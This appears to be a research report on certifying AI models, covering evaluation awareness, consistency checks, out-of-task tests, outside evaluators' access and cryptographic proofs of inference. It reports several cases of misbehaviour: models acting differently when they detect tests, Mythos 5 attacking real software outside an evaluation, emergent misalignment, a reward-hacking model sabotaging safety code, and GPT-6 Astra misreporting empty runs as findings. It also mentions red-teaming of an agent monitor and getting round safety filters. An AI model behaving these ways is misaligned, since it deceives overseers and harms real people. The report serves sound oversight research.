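Test inputs can form a distribution of their own. If a model can distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, good behaviour in an evaluation is evidence of how it behaves on inputs that look like tests, and a certifier has to infer how it behaves on other inputs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models, often before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. If monitors catch less after release, safety depends more on tests done beforehand, and on whether a model behaves in use as it does in tests.

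A clean result is weaker evidence if the model often suspects that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but in 95 per cent of them considers that it might be in an evaluation. That leaves 150 tests in which it behaved well without raising the possibility. For inputs like those, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Even 2 per cent may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without putting it into words.

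If the same thought occurred in only 5 per cent of real tasks, the Hellinger distance between the tests and real use would be at least 0.75. Weber and colleagues' bound would then allow a model with a perfect test record to fail on 81 per cent of real tasks. The tests alone couldn't rule out such a failure rate, but that doesn't mean it is likely.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect on a certificate depends on whether that recognition changes the model's behaviour. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If invariance were complete, recognition would not weaken a certificate.

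Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools, looking for signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. A certifier needs that information to correct a failure rate measured in tests.

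AISI faced the same uncertainty with two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but it could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they detected that they were being evaluated.

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with this. With access to the activations, they can look for signs that the model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. They can also suppress that awareness by altering the activations, which is called steering, and repeat the test. If the model then behaved differently, that would be strong evidence that recognising the test affects its behaviour. An unchanged result is harder to interpret, because some awareness may remain and the altered model is not the one people will use.

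Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks the situation is simulated, because the model may also mistake real situations for simulated ones and behave the same way in them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 left the bounds of a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to attack real people's software. In replications, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

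## What do additional evaluation tasks reveal?

Researchers gave Mythos 5 two tasks, an exercise and a direct question about it. The model's attacks in the exercise contradicted its answers about attacking, which the researchers could see only because they used both tasks.

Shen uses the term out-of-task evaluation for measuring a model on something other than its training task. A new task may not need new inputs or runs, because a certifier can reach a new conclusion by applying a different calculation to existing outputs.

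Suppose X-ray software gets 900 of 1,000 scans right, and the scans come from two groups of patients.

| Patients | Scans | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Group B | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The accuracy task returns 90 per cent. A fairness task that subtracts one group's error rate from the other's returns 25 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 18 to 32. The accuracy does not determine the gap, since software with 80 errors in group A and 20 in group B would also be 90 per cent accurate but have no gap.

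Shen gives the example of a model that does badly on a fairness task that its developers did not train it for. He concludes that the model is unfair, by the task's definition of fairness, on the training distribution and probably on other data. The conclusion about other data is an inference about a new distribution and needs the same support as any other such inference.

### Tasks that need no correct answers

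Both calculations above require correct diagnoses. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) designed tasks for cases where nobody has the correct answers, such as forecasts or the judgements of a chess program that plays better than any human. Each check uses inputs that are related in a way that determines how their correct answers must be related. If the model's answers are not related in that way, at least one of them is wrong.

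The simplest checks test for invariance. For example, if a chess position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board cannot change who is winning, so the program's evaluation should stay the same.

Other checks use the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance that a share price will rise tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, a 50 per cent chance that it will not. These add up to 120 per cent instead of 100, so the errors total at least 20 points. At least one answer is therefore off by 10 points or more, though the check can't show which.

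Passing this check proves much less than failing it. If the true chance of a rise is 20 per cent, a model that gives 70 per cent for a rise and 30 per cent for no rise passes, although both answers are wrong by 50 points. The check measures only the sum, so equal errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model that answers 50 per cent to every question always passes. Passing with two options also doesn't guarantee passing with more. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a pattern in which judgements of a hypothesis and its opposite add up to about one, but judgements of three or more exhaustive hypotheses add up to more than one.

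Consistency checks are easy to run in large numbers because nobody has to label the data. Their results also give a lower bound on the error rate. If the sum of the two answers is off by more than 20 points in 10 per cent of question pairs, then at least 5 per cent of all answers are off by more than 10 points.

### How consistent are strong models?

Fluri and colleagues tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on questions about future events. On 175 pairs of opposite questions, where the two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, GPT-4's totals were off by more than 20 points in 10.9 per cent of cases, compared with 52.6 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 did far worse on a check based on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, with large violations in 58.8 per cent of cases.

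The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. The rate of large violations on opposite questions fell to 2.9 per cent, but on paraphrased questions it rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and the Bayes' rule results did not improve. So if developers have trained or prompted a model to pass one check, passing it is weak evidence that the model is consistent in general.

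Playing strength does not guarantee consistency either. The chess program Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored 200,000 positions, its rating changed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of them (0.09 per cent).

Current language models pass most of the simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on a harder one. The model reads some records, such as a news source's past reports, and has to judge whether a new report is true. The answer depends on whether the source is careful, which the records suggest but do not state. Suppose the model puts the chance that the source is careful at 60 per cent, and the chance that the report is true at 90 per cent if the source is careful and 30 per cent if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the chance that the report is true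 should be

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

If the model answers 80 per cent when asked directly, its judgements contradict each other. Potash asked for each probability in a separate call, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. GLM 5.3's average discrepancy was as large as Gemini's, but most of it came from answers that changed with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would reduce it.

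Potash's questions had known correct answers, so the study could also test how well consistency predicts accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent model, had an average discrepancy of 0.08 between its own answers and an average error of 0.34 against the correct ones. Both are measured on the log-odds scale, which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 100 per cent. Within every model, larger discrepancies went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

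*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures inconsistency by how much money someone could make from it. The model that gave 70 and 50 per cent for the share price would pay 70 cents for a bet that pays €1 if the price rises and 50 cents for one that pays €1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both bets collects €1.20 and pays out €1 whether the price rises or not. In tests on stock market data, more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Consistency can therefore help decide which model to examine more closely, but certifying a model's accuracy still requires comparing its answers with the correct ones.

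### Right once and right every time

A certifier can also check whether a model gets a question right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

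The researchers computed several scores from the same answers. One is accuracy on a single try. Another is the chance that four answers drawn from the six given to a question are all correct, multiplied across the four questions in a family, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. If a model answers three questions perfectly and gets the fourth right five times out of six, its single-try accuracy for the family is 23/24, or 96 per cent. Only five of the 15 ways to draw four answers from the fourth question's six avoid the wrong one, so the model's chance of 16 correct answers is 33 per cent.

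The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries and averaged 86 per cent on the stricter score. The table shows four of the 18 models.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some of this drop is expected, because a model has more chances to make a mistake in 16 answers than in one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 per cent, of the time. Its actual score is higher because its errors cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes, which are the only ones where asking again can help.

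Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong, so the exam does not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They also kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, and even then 9 per cent of the human answers were wrong. The score also depends on what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6 per cent of the time, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its stricter score from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent.

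### Changes far from the training task

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. In the best-known case, Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new coding requests.

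The researchers asked the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its replies to eight questions they had selected were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned replies to these questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

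Three comparison models helped to narrow down the cause:

- A model fine-tuned on secure code almost never gave misaligned replies, so coding data alone was not responsible.
- Another trained on the same insecure code, but with users who said they needed it for a purpose such as a security class. It also almost never gave misaligned replies, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered.
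- A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests accepted more of them than the insecure-code model did, but gave far fewer misaligned replies to the open questions. The effect was therefore different from an ordinary jailbreak.

No number of additional coding tests would have revealed the change. But if 20 per cent of replies to the right questions are misaligned, a sample of 14 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one, so the hard part is thinking of those questions. The rest of the prompt matters too, since in another version of the experiment fewer than one reply in 1,000 was misaligned unless the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

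*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, with misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. Both studies used data chosen to be harmful.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used conditions closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on real tasks from Anthropic where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage safety research code, in about 12 per cent of attempts at one test. Standard safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. A certifier who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that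 the training had fixed the problem.

### How much does another task add?

Most benchmarks of ability add less information than these examples might suggest, because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measured this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by applying principal component analysis to a table of models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that explains the most variation between models, then a second combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component explained about 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent.

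Even when scores on two benchmarks are strongly correlated, predictions of one from the other can be well off. With a correlation of 0.9, one benchmark explains 81 per cent of the variance in the other, so the typical prediction error is √(1 − 0.81), or 44 per cent, of the original spread. If scores on the second benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions will typically be off by six or seven points. That is accurate enough for a rough ranking, but not for a contract that requires a score of 90 per cent.

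Correlations also look stronger when the table mixes weak and strong models, because weak models do worse at nearly everything. A buyer usually chooses between models of similar overall ability, where specific strengths matter more. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but on the software version it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

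Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, which had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and planning research. Each model had a workspace and a Google account, and made one attempt at each task without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65 per cent of the requirements that human employees would have to meet.

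In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four other models, on work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard for employees, not even the two models that top the index, so a top score on the index did not mean that a model could do the job.

The October tie covers only 11 tasks, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally good at this work. If the difference between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, so chance could easily hide a real difference of 10 points. The work tasks do expose kinds of failure that a short-answer test would miss. In one October experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of runs produced nothing. Hong and colleagues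 report that it then presented the empty runs as a finding about the models.

A task that barely changes the ranking of models can still matter for a certificate. Two benchmarks might rank every model in the same order even though the best model fails 1 per cent of the time on one and 30 per cent on the other, so the ranking on the first would not reveal the failure rate on the second.

### The cost of testing many tasks

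By the exact method for random samples, showing that a model's failure rate on one task is below 1 per cent takes 299 tests without a failure, at 95 per cent confidence. If the certifier wants 20 such bounds that all hold together with 95 per cent confidence, the usual correction divides the 5 per cent risk of error by 20. Each task then needs *n* clean tests, where

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05/20 = 0.0025,

which gives *n* = 597. The number grows slowly, and 1,000 tasks would need 986 clean tests each.

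Twenty tasks take 11,940 runs if each needs its own inputs, but 597 runs are enough if the tasks are different ways of scoring the same outputs, because the correction holds however strongly the results depend on one another. For example, a certifier could score one set of replies for accuracy, politeness, length and leaked private data.

A certificate that requires the model to pass all 20 tasks, and otherwise reports no bound, doesn't need the correction. If the model's failure rate on any task is 1 per cent or more, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that task's 299 tests, and therefore of being approved. But good models will often fail to get approved too. With separate inputs for each task, a model that fails on one input in 1,000 has only about a one in 400 chance of passing all 5,980 tests. A practical certificate would use more tests and allow a few failures.

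Both calculations require the certifier to choose the tasks before seeing the outputs. A certifier who invents a task after reading the outputs can still find a real failure, but a pass on that task does not support a valid bound, because the choice of task may have depended on the result.

### What access each task needs

| Kind of task | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|
| Rescoring old outputs, such as comparing error rates between groups | Records of the outputs, with correct answers and group membership |
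| Repeated tries and consistency checks | Black-box access with chosen inputs, each in a fresh conversation |
| Open questions unrelated to the training task | Black-box access and a reliable grader |
| Office work | Black-box access, tools, accounts and expert graders |
| Comparing a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities | Grey-box access |
| Using internals to search for inconsistencies | White-box access |

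Black-box access is enough for most of these tasks, but testing on random inputs can make a model look more consistent than it is. Fluri and colleagues replaced random chess positions with a search that repeatedly altered positions to make the program's ratings more inconsistent. The search used only those ratings and found up to nine times as many of the largest violations as random positions did.

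They also tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact of a case flipped the prediction only if it had been close to 50 per cent. They then used the model's attention weights, which require white-box access, to pick the fact that most influenced the model. Paraphrasing that fact flipped half of the predictions of no violation.

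## What access do outside evaluators get, and can they certify a model without holding its weights?

The developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) decide which outsiders can test a model before release, and for how long, even when the tests need only queries. A few evaluators now work inside the companies and see far more, though they can't publish everything they find.

### Tests before release

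Outside evaluators usually test an unreleased model for a short time. OpenAI gives outside teams early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and lets them apply their own methods. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists one such test from July 2026, in which Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. Comparisons with checkpoints can show whether a behaviour appeared late in training, which tests of the finished model alone cannot.

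Evaluators often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK government's AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run thousands of automated queries, and so to produce an average-case certificate on tasks that already have a grader. It leaves little time to design new tasks or repeat a test that went wrong.

Some developers also share chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues point out that chains of thought help evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. Certifying that a model lacks a dangerous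 ability depends on that distinction.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. If those teams can inspect activations and retrain models, METR can produce almost any white-box certificate. METR publishes its findings and Anthropic can't veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

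The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has a certificate's conclusion but can't judge how well the evidence supports it. METR had the right to disclose which findings depended on redacted material, so readers know which ones they are taking on trust. They are also trusting METR's reading of that material, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

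The arrangement did let METR disagree with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI announced a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, which determines what it can certify. Assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

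A narrowly scoped evaluation can still find flaws. In a project that METR published in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability is a counterexample, so it is valid even though the test was short.

### What the law allows

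All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. In the European Union, the AI Act gives the European Commission powers that do not. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

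Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access to a model through APIs or other appropriate technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. With that access, the Commission can get average-case certificates and counterexamples even if the provider is unwilling. The article doesn't mention weights, so a provider could dispute a demand for white-box access.

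The EU also has a Code of Practice for such models. Companies that sign it promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each of these three phrases:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Certificates it could support |
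|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Average-case bounds and counterexamples |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities | Also bounds on rare outputs from token probabilities, and tests aimed at known weaknesses |
| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation | Also tampering tests, evidence from activations, and proofs where feasible |

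### How far auditors rely on the company's word

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence their findings deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommend that level as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires giving auditors more non-public information and having them assess the whole company. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

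Even extensive access can leave an evaluator with little assurance. For example, an evaluator with full white-box access to a set of weights may still have to trust the company's statement that customers use the same weights.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. This requirement suits sampling certificates, because their bounds already assume fixed weights, decoding settings and system prompts.

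In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators are ready to verify anything about loss of control over AI. Companies seldom make standardised claims about this risk that outsiders could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to. The kind of contract Shen describes therefore doesn't exist yet for this risk. Cotra concludes that the evidence should be public, because a field can't develop standards while it relies on judgements that outsiders can't examine. Brundage and colleagues think that publication alone can't create well-founded trust, since many details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them.

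Redaction makes some kinds of claim harder to check than others. To check a bound on a failure rate, a reader needs the number of tests, the number of failures, the distribution of inputs and the reliability of the grader, and a company can usually publish these without revealing much sensitive information. To check a judgement about how fast AI is speeding up research, a reader needs the internal evidence, which Anthropic redacted.

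### Security and secure rooms

Developers have several reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get round them, and a leak would help attackers. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Setting up safeguards also takes staff time, and the people who can do it may be busy.

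Outside evaluators could leak confidential information. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

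Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle the same problems. A company can let evaluators read documents in a supervised room on its premises, give them temporary accounts that expire automatically, and log every file they open. A single contact person and standard terms would save staff time. The company can also give evaluators de facto white-box access to the model by running their code on its own machines. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive to share, though someone would also have to certify that system.

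However, evaluators without a copy of the weights can't repeat the work later unless the developer agrees. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that reproducing a test may require the weights. Evaluators working on someone else's machines also have to trust that the program loaded the right model.

### Committing to a model

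Cryptography can remove the need for that trust. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. In a simple version, this is a short string that a hash function computes from the weights file. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string, so the provider can't later pass off other weights as the committed ones. Adding a random number to the file before hashing stops outsiders from testing guesses about its contents.

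The provider then has to show that a reply came from the committed weights without revealing them. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. To check that a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, one can pick a random vector *r* and test whether

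*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest provider returns a matrix *C* whose last entry is 51. With *r* = (3, 5), *Br* is (45, 61) and *A*(*Br*) is (167, 379), while *Cr* is (167, 384), which exposes the error. If the checker draws each entry of *r* at random from *p* possible numbers, a false product passes with probability at most 1/*p*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

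This check requires the checker to see *A* and *B*, so the provider needs a way to hide the weights. In one family of methods, the prover (the provider's program) writes an encoded record of the whole calculation and commits to it. The encoding spreads any error across much of the record, so the checker needs to examine only a few random places. A hash function determines those places after the prover has committed, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages. The prover also mixes random numbers into the record so that the places the checker examines reveal nothing about the weights.

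Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) explains that the system turns a proof of this family into one that relies only on hash functions.

### Proving a test score

FlashProve proves one response at a time, but an evaluator can build a certificate for a test score from many such proofs. Suppose the contract allows a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent, and the model is Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters on which Anthropic tested FlashProve. The procedure could run as follows, with timings based on Anthropic's measurements and requests of 1,024 tokens, the maximum length:

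1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. Computing it takes about 39 minutes, and it covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. The evaluator fixes a grading rule and only then draws 3,000 random prompts from the contract's distribution, so the provider can't adjust the weights to suit them.
3. The evaluator sends each prompt with a random seed, and the provider returns the model's reply.
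4. The provider generates a proof for each reply, in batches of 24 requests. On one H100, a powerful graphics processor, this takes nearly eight hours in total.
5. The evaluator checks every proof against the commitment and counts a missing or invalid proof as a failure. The proofs take up about 56 gigabytes. Checking one takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so 24 threads working on different proofs would need about 45 minutes if they didn't slow each other down.
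6. The evaluator grades the replies and calculates the exact bound. If there are no failures, the failure rate of the committed model is below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The seed in step 3 matters because a provider that chooses its own seed can generate several replies and send the best. If a model gives a harmful reply 10 per cent of the time, a provider that picks the best of three will send a harmful one only 0.1 per cent of the time, and every proof will still be valid. The proof therefore has to cover the random choice of tokens as well as the model's calculations.

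Anyone with the prompts, replies and proofs can check this result. If the prompts have to stay secret, a further proof could cover the grading and the count, and outsiders would see only the commitments and the score. This further proof is easy for multiple-choice questions, but if a language model grades the replies, it also has to cover the grader's calculations, which could take as much work as the test itself.

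A proof can also cover a calculation on the weights. Interval arithmetic showed that the output of the two-input network described earlier never exceeds 3. The provider of such a network could prove that the same calculation on its committed weights gives a bound of 3. This would certify the network's worst-case output without revealing the weights. For a large network, the provider would first have to find a useful bound, which remains the harder problem.

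### What the proofs cost

Generating the proofs is the main computational burden. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times the processor time of running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The eight hours of proving in step 4 therefore correspond to six or seven minutes of ordinary use. An overhead this large is practical for a test, but not for every customer's request.

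In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that privacy-preserving tools of this kind probably had to become more efficient on large computations before anyone could rely on them at scale. Razzaq reports that FlashProve is orders of magnitude faster than earlier open-source systems on the same model. It is fast partly because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the prover's work depends on that number. Proofs for a model that uses more parameters per token would take more computation. The 1,024-token limit also rules out long conversations and nearly all agent tasks.

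The certificate also depends on the software. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and wrote two programs for checking FlashProve's output. One is a slow reference version in Lean, and the other is fast and gave the same result as the reference on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. Nobody has formally verified the prover. A bug there can't make a sound checker accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights.

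### What a valid proof leaves open

Customers still need to know whether the committed model is the one that answers them. The provider can generate proofs after replying, so a regulator could pick requests at random and demand proofs only for those. If a provider uses a cheaper model for one request in 20, checking 59 random requests gives a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Statistical comparisons of answers are much less reliable at that rate of substitution. Proving one request in 1,000 would add only 7 to 9 per cent to the provider's computing costs.

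Spot checks work only if the ordinary service computes exactly what the prover computes. Anthropic's measurements used 4-bit weights for the proofs and 8-bit weights for the comparison with ordinary use. The two versions can give different replies to the same prompt, so an honest provider that committed to one and served the other would fail the checks. For the certificate to cover the whole product, the proof must also cover filters and hidden system prompts.

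The proof doesn't show that the test data suit the contract. A proven score on scans from hospital A is still evidence only about hospital A. If the vendor chose the scans, it may have picked easy ones or used them in training. A hospital can avoid this by supplying fresh scans, but the proof keeps only the weights secret, so the vendor will see the scans when it runs the model on them.

A proof also cannot make up for a badly chosen task, or expose a model that behaves well only while it is being tested, because the committed weights did produce the replies in the test.
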